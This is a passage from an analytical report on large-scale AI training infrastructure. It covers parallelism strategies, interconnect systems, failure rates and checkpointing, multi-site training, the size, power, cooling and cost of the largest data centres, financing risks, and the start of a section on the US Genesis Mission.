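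**data each chip sends = 2(N − 1)/N × gradient size**

With two replicas, each chip sends its gradient once. With twelve, it sends 1.83 times the gradient's size, and with any number it sends less than twice that size. Extra replicas add little traffic per chip, but they add transfers, and each transfer brings a delay.

The amount of data sent between replicas can be small. A trillion-parameter model has a 16-bit gradient of 2 terabytes, but if each replica spreads the model over 8,192 chips, each chip handles only 244 megabytes of it. In a ring of twelve replicas, each chip would send about 450 megabytes per step. This would take about a hundredth of a second at around 40 gigabytes per second, the rate Salpekar and colleagues measured between distant parts of a cluster. The transfer can also overlap with the backward calculation. Traffic inside a replica is much heavier, especially in "fully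 sharded" data parallelism, where each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest when it needs them.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices so that several chips share the multiplication within one layer. The chips have to combine partial results in every layer, on both the forward and backward passes, and often sit idle while they wait. Tensor-parallel groups therefore belong inside the scale-up domain, the group of chips with the fastest links between them. In an H100 cluster, that is usually one server of eight chips.

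Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers, called a stage. A stage sends its activations to the next stage and receives gradients back, which is light enough traffic for the slower scale-out network that joins scale-up domains into a cluster. The drawback is idle time. The last stage has nothing to do until the first piece of work has passed through all the others, and the first stage runs out of new work while the later ones finish. To shorten the wait, developers cut the batch into small pieces called micro-batches. With p stages and m micro-batches,

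**idle share = (p − 1)/(m + p − 1)**

In a 16-stage pipeline, each stage would be idle 48% of the time with 16 micro-batches and 19% of the time with 64. Meta reduced the idle time further by giving each chip several separate, shorter runs of layers.

The formula closely predicted the result of an experiment described in the white paper *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025). Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing trained a model, split into six stages, on 24 Nvidia H20 chips. The formula gives 25% idle time with 15 micro-batches and 7% with 64, so training should run 24% faster with the larger batch. The measured speed rose 23%, from 337 to 415 tokens per second per chip. Developers can't keep enlarging the batch, though, because beyond a certain size the extra text in each step does little to improve the model.

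Expert parallelism places the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, called experts, on different chips. In each layer that has experts, every chip sends its tokens' activations to the chips that hold the experts selected for those tokens, then gets the results back. All the chips exchange data at once, and the traffic changes with the text, so expert parallelism also works best inside the scale-up domain, if the domain is large enough.

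| Form | What it divides | What the chips send | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Matrices within a layer | Partial results, in every layer | Scale-up domain |
| Expert | Experts within a layer | Activations to and from experts | Scale-up domain if possible |
| Pipeline | Groups of layers | Activations and their gradients, between neighbouring stages | Scale-out network |
| Data | The batch | Parameter gradients, once per step | Slowest links, even between buildings |

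Large runs combine these forms. For most of Llama 3's training, Meta used groups of eight chips for tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 replicas, for a total of 16,384 chips (8 × 16 × 128). To train on very long texts, it also divided each text among 16 groups of chips, which left only enough chips for eight replicas.

The order matters more as clusters grow. In *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), Meta's engineers compare delays within a cluster of more than 100,000 chips. A message takes seven times as long to arrive between racks as within a rack, 15 times as long between zones of a building, and 30 times as long between buildings.

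### Nvidia's NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

The size of the scale-up domain determines how much tensor and expert traffic can stay on fast links. Nvidia's standard rack, the NVL72, holds 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. According to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for such systems, 12 of these racks hold 32 chips each and the other four hold network switches.

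Epoch AI describes both networks as non-blocking, meaning all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Nvidia uses copper cables throughout. Huawei uses copper within a rack and optical links between racks, because its system is too spread out for copper alone.

| | NVL72 (Blackwell) | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
| Link speed per chip, each way | 0.9 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |
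| Combined link speed, each way | 65 TB/s | 154 TB/s |
| Peak speed in 16 bits | About 180 petaflop/s | About 290 petaflop/s |
| Combined memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s |

On paper, CloudMatrix has 1.6 times the arithmetic speed of NVL72 and more than twice the memory bandwidth, but it needs over five times as many chips. Each Ascend chip has slower links than an NVL72 chip, but its arithmetic is slower by a larger factor, so CloudMatrix has about 1.5 times as much link capacity relative to its computing speed. Its 49 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory can hold the training state of a three-trillion-parameter model.

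The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts and Nvidia's NVL72 about 145. Huawei's system is also faster, so it uses roughly 2.4 times as much power for the same 16-bit speed.

Cost is harder to compare because list prices are not public. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs $40,000, which puts the chips in an NVL72 at $2.9 million. It assumes $20,000 for the 950DT, which is newer than the 910C. If a 910C costs the same as a 950DT, the chips in a CloudMatrix come to $7.7 million, or about 1.7 times as much per unit of 16-bit speed as those in an NVL72. Including switches and optical links would probably widen the gap.

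Traffic that leaves either system moves to a slower network. On an NVL72, the speed per chip drops ninefold, to 0.1 terabytes per second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a similar separation, with one network inside the system, another between systems and a third for the rest of the data centre.

Both companies are building larger domains. Nvidia's Rubin version of the NVL72 doubles the link speed, and a 576-chip system is due in 2028. Huawei showed its 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD at a July 2026 conference in Shanghai, where almost every major computing vendor displayed a large scale-up system, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

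The SuperPoD's size is not directly comparable with the NVL72's. Huawei can't build a non-blocking network for that many chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system. Each chip can send data into the network at the advertised link speed of 1 terabyte per second, but a message to a distant pod shares several links with other traffic and may arrive much more slowly.

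A large domain of this kind should suit models with many experts, because each chip can hold fewer of them. The messages between chips are tiny, so the number a chip can send per second matters more than the bandwidth of its links. But Epoch AI finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that larger systems make up for Huawei's weaker chips.

### Measured utilisation

Meta reached 43% utilisation when training Llama 3 on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. The total batch size stayed the same, so doubling the number of model replicas halved each replica's share of the batch and left fewer pieces of work to keep its pipeline full. Utilisation fell to 38% in the training stage with very long texts.

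The best figure from a much larger cluster comes from Salpekar and colleagues, who ran a test on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings. Each chip sustained about 450 teraflop/s on a model with several trillion parameters. That is about 45% of the H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, or 23% of its 8-bit peak if the run used 8-bit numbers. The test was short, but it suggests that a good network can keep 98,000 chips about as busy as 16,000.

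Better communication software can speed up training. Si and colleagues report that Meta's own library shortened training steps for its Llama 4 models by up to 12%. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025), from a group of Chinese companies and universities, reports that a similar effort raised training throughput by up to 5.28%. On a 100,000-chip cluster, a 5% gain is equivalent to adding 5,000 chips.

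All these figures describe a cluster while it is running. They leave out the time it spends broken.

### How often large clusters fail

If each chip fails independently at a steady rate, doubling the number of chips halves the average time between failures. The best-known record is from Llama 3, whose training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions over a 54-day period, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour.

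About 78% of the interruptions to Llama 3's training had confirmed or suspected hardware causes, and most came from the GPUs or their memory. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

Meta's later data suggest that the proportional rule is too optimistic for the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues report that a job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight chips to a server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours. At the same rate per server, a job on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every 50 minutes, but they report an interruption every 18 minutes. This may be because new hardware often fails more, or because a network across several buildings has more parts that can fail.

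Meta had reduced faults in the GPUs' arithmetic circuits to 7% of interruptions on the 32,000-chip job, partly by removing malfunctioning chips quickly. High-bandwidth memory had become the leading cause, at 23%.

A damaged chip may produce wrong numbers without giving an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Wan and colleagues explain that this is so harmful in training because the all-reduce adds one chip's bad gradient to the other chips' gradients, which spreads the error and hides where it came from. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million.

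Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, cites Google's estimate that one occurred every week or two during Gemini training.

Hangs can be nearly as wasteful, because a stalled job may log nothing until it times out after 30 or 60 minutes. Engineers also interrupt training to change a job's code or data. These restarts made up 17% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted across ByteDance's training jobs in three months.

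### How often to save

When a synchronous run fails, every chip goes back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and repeats the work done since. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but spends more time on checkpoints.

Let s be the time a save takes, T the interval between saves and M the average time between failures. Saving takes up a share s/T of the run. A failure falls on average halfway through an interval and so costs T/2 of work, which makes the repeated share T/(2M). The total loss is s/T + T/(2M). It is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

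**best interval = √(2 × s × M)**

**share of time lost = √(2 × s/M)**

If a cluster fails every 30 minutes and each save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is about 7.7 minutes, and the cluster loses 26% of its time. If a save takes five seconds, the best interval is 2.2 minutes and the loss falls to 7.5%. These figures assume that training stops during a save and that saves are short compared with the time between failures.

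For Llama 3, Meta built a storage system that could sustain 2 terabytes per second. At that rate, saving the 16 terabytes of state for a trillion-parameter model would take eight seconds. Newer methods avoid most of this pause in training. *FailBench* (Aljbab, 2026) lists copying the state into other machines' memory, writing to disk while training continues, and saving only just before a shutdown. ByteDance's system saves at every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%, and keeps spare servers ready. Wan and colleagues report that up to 97% of its time went to useful training over three months on 9,600 chips.

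### Training through a failure

Even with fast saving, Meta needs about ten minutes to restart training on 100,000 chips. In that time it has to replace the faulty hardware, reconnect the chips, load the checkpoint and get through the slow first step. Reconnecting alone takes about 200 seconds on 98,000 chips, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000. If a failure comes every 18 minutes, only eight of those minutes go to training, or 44%, before subtracting the time spent repeating work.

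Salpekar and colleagues divided about 98,000 chips into 12 replicas of 8,192 so that training can continue when a chip fails. The affected replica drops out and the other 11 carry on. Once repaired, it copies the current state from a healthy replica and contributes a gradient of zero to its first all-reduce, after which it holds the same parameters as the others. Meta can therefore save to permanent storage only every 100 steps, or about 33 minutes. With saves that far apart, an ordinary synchronous run that failed every 18 minutes would usually fail before reaching the next one.

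Meta calculates that this raises useful time to 80%, assuming that each failure stops the whole cluster for three minutes and then slows it to eleven-twelfths of its normal speed for seven minutes.

The test itself went somewhat worse. The cluster stalled for about three minutes when the engineers shut down a replica, and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. With those stalls, useful time would be about 71%. The engineers found that a software bug and a system that smooths sudden changes in power demand had together added 90 seconds. Fixing both should bring the total stall close to three minutes, but they had yet to confirm this at full scale.

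At 45% utilisation and 80% useful time, the cluster would average 36% of its peak speed over the whole run. With ordinary restarts, it would average 20%.

Dropping replicas reduces the amount of text the model trains on in each step, which could in principle harm the result. Meta tested this on 256 chips with much smaller models and found no lasting difference, even when it removed three replicas at once. Google has reported that its Gemini training system also continues with fewer chips after a local failure.

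### Training across several sites

A programme may have to use several sites if no single one has enough power or chips. The distance between sites adds delay. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre, while messages within Llama 3's cluster took tens of microseconds at most. Long-distance links are also expensive and often carry other traffic.

Tensor parallelism is not feasible over such distances, but data parallelism is more practical. Suppose two sites each hold a replica of a trillion-parameter model and exchange 16-bit gradients at every step. By the all-reduce formula, each site sends 2 terabytes per step. If a step takes 20 seconds, as in Meta's large cluster, a link of 800 gigabits per second would be enough. That is twice the 400 gigabits per second that each chip had in Llama 3's cluster.

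Other methods communicate far less. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then shares only the overall change in the parameters. With an exchange every 500 steps, the link in the example would need to average 1.6 gigabits per second. The copies can drift apart between exchanges, which would make the combined model improve more slowly. In 2024 Prime Intellect demonstrated a version of the method at a small scale, training a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents.

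Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published little about their training runs across several campuses. Meta's four-building test is the best documented, though the buildings were close together. Meta kept each replica within one building and sent only data-parallel traffic between buildings.

China has made the boldest public claim about linking distant computing centres. In December 2025 it began operating the Future Network Test Facility, also called the China Environment for Network Innovation, which connects 40 cities with 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre. The project's director, Liu Yunjie, told Science and Technology Daily that computing centres joined by the network reach 98% of the efficiency of a single centre, according to Gizmodo (2025).

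The figure probably comes from the Purple Mountain Laboratories white paper from four months earlier, which reports almost exactly the same number. The link is uncertain because the training times differ. In China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), Liu describes a model with around 100 billion parameters that needs about 16 seconds per training round. The white paper's model has 101 billion parameters, but its steps took nearly a minute or longer.

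The white paper's tests used 24 H20s split between two clusters connected by more than 2,000 kilometres of fibre. Unlike Meta, Purple Mountain Laboratories put the boundary between pipeline stages on the long link, so that only activations and their gradients had to cross it.

| Test | Step at one site | Step across two sites | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic setup | 60.7 s | 68.4 s | 88.75% |
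| Communication overlaps with computing | 60.7 s | 64.4 s | 94.26% |
| Larger batch | 210.4 s | 214.8 s | 97.95% |

The 98% comes from the larger batch. Distance added 4.4 seconds to each step in that test, slightly more than in the previous one, but each step was more than three times as long, so the delay was a smaller share of it. The 94% figure also slightly overstates how well the long-distance setup performs, because the single-site run in the comparison didn't use overlapping.

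The result also depends on how much network capacity is available for training. When the engineers added competing traffic to the link, a step in the basic setup took 171 seconds. Reserving capacity for the training traffic brought it back to 70 seconds. With a link of only 400 megabits per second between the sites, a step took 185 seconds.

These are useful engineering results, but 24 H20s together are only as fast at arithmetic as three to four H100s. The tests therefore can't show whether a frontier run would keep 98% of its speed with tens of thousands of chips, far more traffic and a failure every few minutes. 周 and colleagues expect the system to serve mainly companies that adapt existing models on a few dozen rented chips. They think developers of the largest general models will still prefer sites in the same city that use the same kind of chip.

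## How large the leading sites are, and what limits them

Companies own nearly all the largest AI sites, so private machines are the benchmark for any national programme. In late November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 1.475 million H100e. That is over 130 times the computing power of LineShine, which tops the TOP500, and more than half of the 2.6 million H100e that China's industry ministry reports for the whole country.

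### The record for a single site

Epoch AI estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its series of record-holding sites shows how quickly the lead has changed. The last two rows come from its later work on Colossus 2.

| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
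| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

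Epoch AI fitted a trend to the records up to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months. The rate is uncertain because there are so few points. Epoch AI also expects only about 80% of its size estimates for record-holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true size. It repeated the fit 1,000 times with random errors of that kind added, and most results lay between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, a doubling every five to ten months. The November figure for Colossus 2, which came after the fit, is very close to the 1.45 million that the trend predicts.

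Electrical power has grown more slowly than computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3 times a year. Dividing the growth rate of computing power by that of electrical power shows that each megawatt at the largest sites provides about 1.4 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier, because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity.

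In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be clearly larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected about 3.5 million H100e for QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa in November 2027 and 3.7 million for Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million for that site at the end of 2028.

### Why the largest site by power may not have the most computing power

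Until late November, which site was largest depended on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first on 6 November, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power (the electricity available to computing equipment). Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. By computing power, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first and New Carlisle third. An expansion later that month put Colossus 2 first on both measures, according to Epoch AI's newer figures.

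| Site | Main users | IT power | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Abilene | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

The last column explains the difference. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips, which deliver about the same peak speed per megawatt as H100s. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s and gets about 50% more. If both of Epoch AI's projections for Stargate New Mexico hold, it should reach about 2,900 H100e per megawatt, and its 1,750 megawatts would support more than three times the computing power of Colossus 2.

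Power is often better observed than computing capacity. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates IT power first and converts it to H100e using the efficiency of the chips each company mostly buys, so a wrong guess about the chips makes the H100e figure wrong even if the power figure is right. The power estimates have errors too, with 80% falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The changing estimates for Prometheus are a good reason to treat the lower rankings with caution. It held the record at 760,000 H100e in Epoch AI's June data, ranked below a 637,000 H100e Google site in a November list, and was back at 770,000 by the end of that month.

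### Why a site is larger than a training run

Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, even if they don't share a network. The chips at a site also arrive in batches. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes a SpaceX filing that describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors, a second of 110,000 GB300s and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. A developer could link these batches for one job, but the site's total chip count doesn't show whether anyone has.

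Some sites serve several companies. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic and Cursor, which makes coding software, use part of them. During a large training run, developers also need chips for experiments and for answering users' requests. Some capacity is always idle or under repair, and a site's average power draw is typically 60–80% of its maximum.

If every chip at Colossus 2 worked on one training run for 100 days at 35% utilisation, the run would use about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eleven times the estimate for Grok 3. This is the upper limit for the site under those assumptions, and a run may use far fewer chips. Meta's test on about 98,000 H100s used the equivalent of 7% of Colossus 2. A developer could also exceed the limit by joining several campuses for one run, though Epoch AI calls this uncommon.

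### How companies overtook governments

Private companies have only recently come to dominate AI computing. In 2019 the leading AI machine was Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee. It had 27,648 Nvidia chips, drew 13 megawatts and cost about $200 million. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's first Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and drew 300 megawatts. Its hardware was worth about $7 billion, and it ran at more than 50 times Summit's speed.

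These figures come from Pilz and colleagues, whose dataset is still the best record of the change. They searched the web, existing lists and company announcements for AI machines that were at least 1% as fast as the leading one when they opened. They found 501 from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones. They measured growth using the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. Speed grew 2.5-fold each year, with about equal contributions from using more chips and using faster ones. Each year, power needs also doubled and hardware cost grew 1.9-fold.

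The dataset is missing about half of Meta's computing power, all of Apple's, and about half of the machines behind the 25 largest known training runs. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the dataset probably understates the private share. Even so, it shows the public share down to about 15% by 2025. The leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. At those rates, the ratio between them grows eightfold in six years.

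Pilz and colleagues put the United States' share of the computing power at about 75% in March 2025 and China's at about 15%. Their estimate of China's share had reached about 40% in early 2022, but they couldn't tell whether the high share was real or a result of missing data.

Newer counts give similar results for the United States but leave China's share in doubt. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses Epoch AI's later list of clusters up to 2025, gives 77.6% for the United States and 10.8% for China. Only 482 of the 786 clusters had a known location and speed. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China had three of the more than 60 giant sites that Epoch AI was tracking in July 2026. Globaia's *The Build-out* warns against reading much into such a count, since open sources can verify only a few Chinese sites. One site with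 a published estimate, Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### The world total

Calculating a share of the world's computing power also requires a current total, and the usual figure is out of date. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that figure, a January 2026 estimate of more than 15 million H100e, which would draw over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's June data put sales through the end of 2025 at 20.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a doubling time of seven months for both the world total and the largest site.

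Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100e, which alone would more than double the June figure and take the total past 40 million by the end of the year. The sites in Liang's report had 12 million H100e and made up 27% of the world's deployed computing power, which implies a total of 44 million already in July. That may be too high, because some of the sites were unfinished. But the total was almost certainly above 26 million by September, so China's reported 2.6 million is less than a tenth of it, compared with a sixth of the older total.

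The United States may lose some of its lead over the next few years. In late 2025 it had about three-quarters of the 23 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction, according to Arnold (2026) of the research firm BloombergNEF. Proposals are spreading to other regions faster than construction is. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that North America accounted for 64% of the power in new plans for large sites in the first half of 2026, down from 80% in 2025, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Many proposals are never built, so the construction figure is the better guide to the near future.

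### Electricity

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2026 and projected that the leading machine would have 500,000 H100e of computing power and need 600 megawatts. Colossus 2 had more than twice that computing power and needed over 900 megawatts, not counting cooling. Extending the same trends to 2030 gives a machine that needs 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues concluded that power would probably become the main limit on growth.

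Generating enough electricity and connecting the site to the grid are both difficult. Before a utility can serve a site that draws as much power as a city, it has to check that its power stations and lines can carry the load, and it may need to build new substations and high-voltage lines. Some developers generate their own electricity while they wait. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. It also installed large batteries, which can absorb sudden swings in demand when thousands of chips pause and restart together.

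The site began drawing power from the grid later. On 29 November Elon Musk wrote that a 500-kilovolt connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the US government, would give the site almost another gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA had given no figure of its own, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts. Two days later Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the connection was live, but Musk is still the only source for the extra gigawatt.

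On-site generation is becoming normal for the largest projects. Uptime Institute finds that the largest proposals would run entirely off the grid. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas plants that American data centre developers plan to build for their own use. By comparison, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 with cooling and other overheads. Developers can't all get turbines and permits at once, so much of the 177 gigawatts will probably be built late or not at all.

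Local opposition is a growing obstacle. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, a Gallup poll in March 2026 found that 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. The map also lists eight projects that residents or courts have contested, blocked or stopped. In *AI Infrastructure's Next Phase*, Vincent (2026) treats "the right to build" as a limit alongside capital and power.

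A government can act on this limit more directly than on the supply of chips. It issues many of the permits, owns land, and in TVA's case owns the utility. But it can't get turbines or transformers sooner without taking them from another buyer, and a company's project may not justify the political backlash from overriding local objections.

### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Chillers remove it by refrigeration. Dry coolers pass warm liquid through large radiators with fans, which takes less power but works less well in hot weather. Colossus 2 has both. It had 121 chillers in September 2025, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, and SpaceXAI has since added long arrays of fans.

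Cooling uses power that could otherwise run chips. Epoch AI assumes that a site needs 1.2 times its IT power at peak if Google, Amazon or a similar company runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. A one-gigawatt supply would leave 833 megawatts for computing in the first case and 714 in the second. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the difference would power about 140,000 H100e, more than the largest site had in September 2024.

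Cooling equipment can also lag behind the chips. Colossus 2 should have about 1,530 megawatts of IT power in early 2027, but Epoch AI expects its permanent coolers to handle only about 1,390. Mobile units could cover the rest. The shortfall seems more likely to add expense and delay than to prevent expansion, since SpaceXAI has added coolers every few months.

Outsiders can measure these sites because the coolers stand outdoors. Epoch AI counts the fans in satellite images and estimates how much heat they can remove. It warns that the estimate could be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans run. In the two cases where it knew the true capacity, its estimates were nearly exact, and elsewhere they came within a factor of 1.5 of figures from other evidence. A government would also have trouble hiding a gigawatt site, because its coolers would be visible.

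### Construction time

Large sites are built quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Some of these times were forecasts because several sites were unfinished, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. In a separate summary, Epoch AI (2025) says reaching one gigawatt can take two years or less.

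That projection was close. Contractors began clearing land in February 2025, and the first 110,000 processors were running by October. The site had 490 megawatts of IT power in April 2026 and 946 in mid-June. With the usual allowance for cooling, its total power passed one gigawatt between those two dates, 13 to 15 months after the start. The project had a head start because the cleared land was next to an existing building.

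Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has gone more slowly. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish it by September 2027. A year later, Epoch AI expected completion in the second quarter of 2028, with 2,263 megawatts of IT power, the most of any site it tracks. Completion dates more than a year away are somewhat doubtful, and so are plans that depend on many sites finishing at once.

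SpaceX has the boldest plan. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that the company wants to add about 13 gigawatts in 2027 and had 3.6 gigawatts under construction in early November. They think it can be done and have identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts. SpaceX would have to build roughly ten times the present Colossus 2 in little more than a year. The speed of one site is good evidence that SpaceX can build fast, but much weaker evidence that there will be enough turbines, transformers and electricians for ten.

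### Cost

Epoch AI put the typical cost in late 2025 at $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, buildings, electrical equipment and cooling. The figure is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, because some of that power is used for things other than chips. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. People often quote a cost per gigawatt without saying whether they mean IT power or total power, which can change the figure by a third.

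Epoch AI estimated the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion in June 2026, when the site had 946 megawatts of IT power. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, somewhat less than is typical. Epoch AI expects the cost to reach $58 billion when the third building is finished. In 2025 it forecast that Fairwater would cost more than $100 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure came to 1.4% of US output in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. Arnold expects the 14 largest listed data centre operators to spend close to $750 billion in 2026, up from less than $450 billion in 2025. In June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

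### Whether money will run out

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Its evidence is Anthropic's $50 billion building programme, announced in November 2025, when the company's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme.

Other companies are borrowing most of this money. A company set up to buy the chips borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who have a claim on the hardware if the payments stop. Broadcom, a supplier of the TPU systems, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Five project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion for the buildings against future rent from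 Fluidstack, a cloud company that will supply Anthropic. Google guarantees part of that rent.

Interest rates give some idea of how much the guarantees matter. The largest part of the guaranteed chip debt pays 5.75%. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. So some investors would lend to Anthropic without a guarantee at a higher rate, but it is unclear whether they would have lent ten times as much.

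The Bank of England is more worried about AI financing. Reuters (2026) reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also thought share prices still looked high on some measures, despite their recent fall.

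In that decline, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that an index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction.

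Epoch AI and the Bank disagree less than it seems. Epoch AI claims that lenders were willing to pay for the next round of sites, while the Bank worries about what happens if the expected profits don't arrive. Anthropic's deals are a fair example of the circularity the Bank describes. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose future sales and owe money on past ones at the same time. A supplier's guarantee is worth least in an industry-wide slump, when lenders would most need it.

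Epoch AI also wrote before the autumn fall, and its strongest evidence is about deals that investors had already signed. Lenders are due to release about $24 billion of the chip money by summer 2027, in stages as the racks arrive. Investor nervousness therefore threatens the sites planned for 2028 more than those under construction. The same partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, and the interest rate on their next few deals will be the best early sign of whether they can. If lenders refuse to lend without a guarantee, or charge much more than 8.5% to do so, Epoch AI's argument will no longer hold.

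The Information's discussion with three cloud companies describes capital as the main bottleneck. That may be true for smaller firms like these, which lack Google's or Amazon's cash flow, even if it is false for the leaders. The US Treasury can borrow at lower interest rates than any of Anthropic's lenders offered, so a slump in private finance would weaken the government's competitors for chips, turbines and sites before it weakened a public programme.

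## Government supercomputers and private clusters in the United States

The US government can borrow cheaply, but it has so far bought little AI computing power. Its main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, depends on companies for much of its capacity. Of the six main machines the Department of Energy announced for its laboratories at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Los Alamos, only Lux was clearly running in early December 2026.

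### The aim of the Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. He put it under the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories run most of the government's largest supercomputers. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the official aim is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. To do this, the department plans to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets in a single platform.

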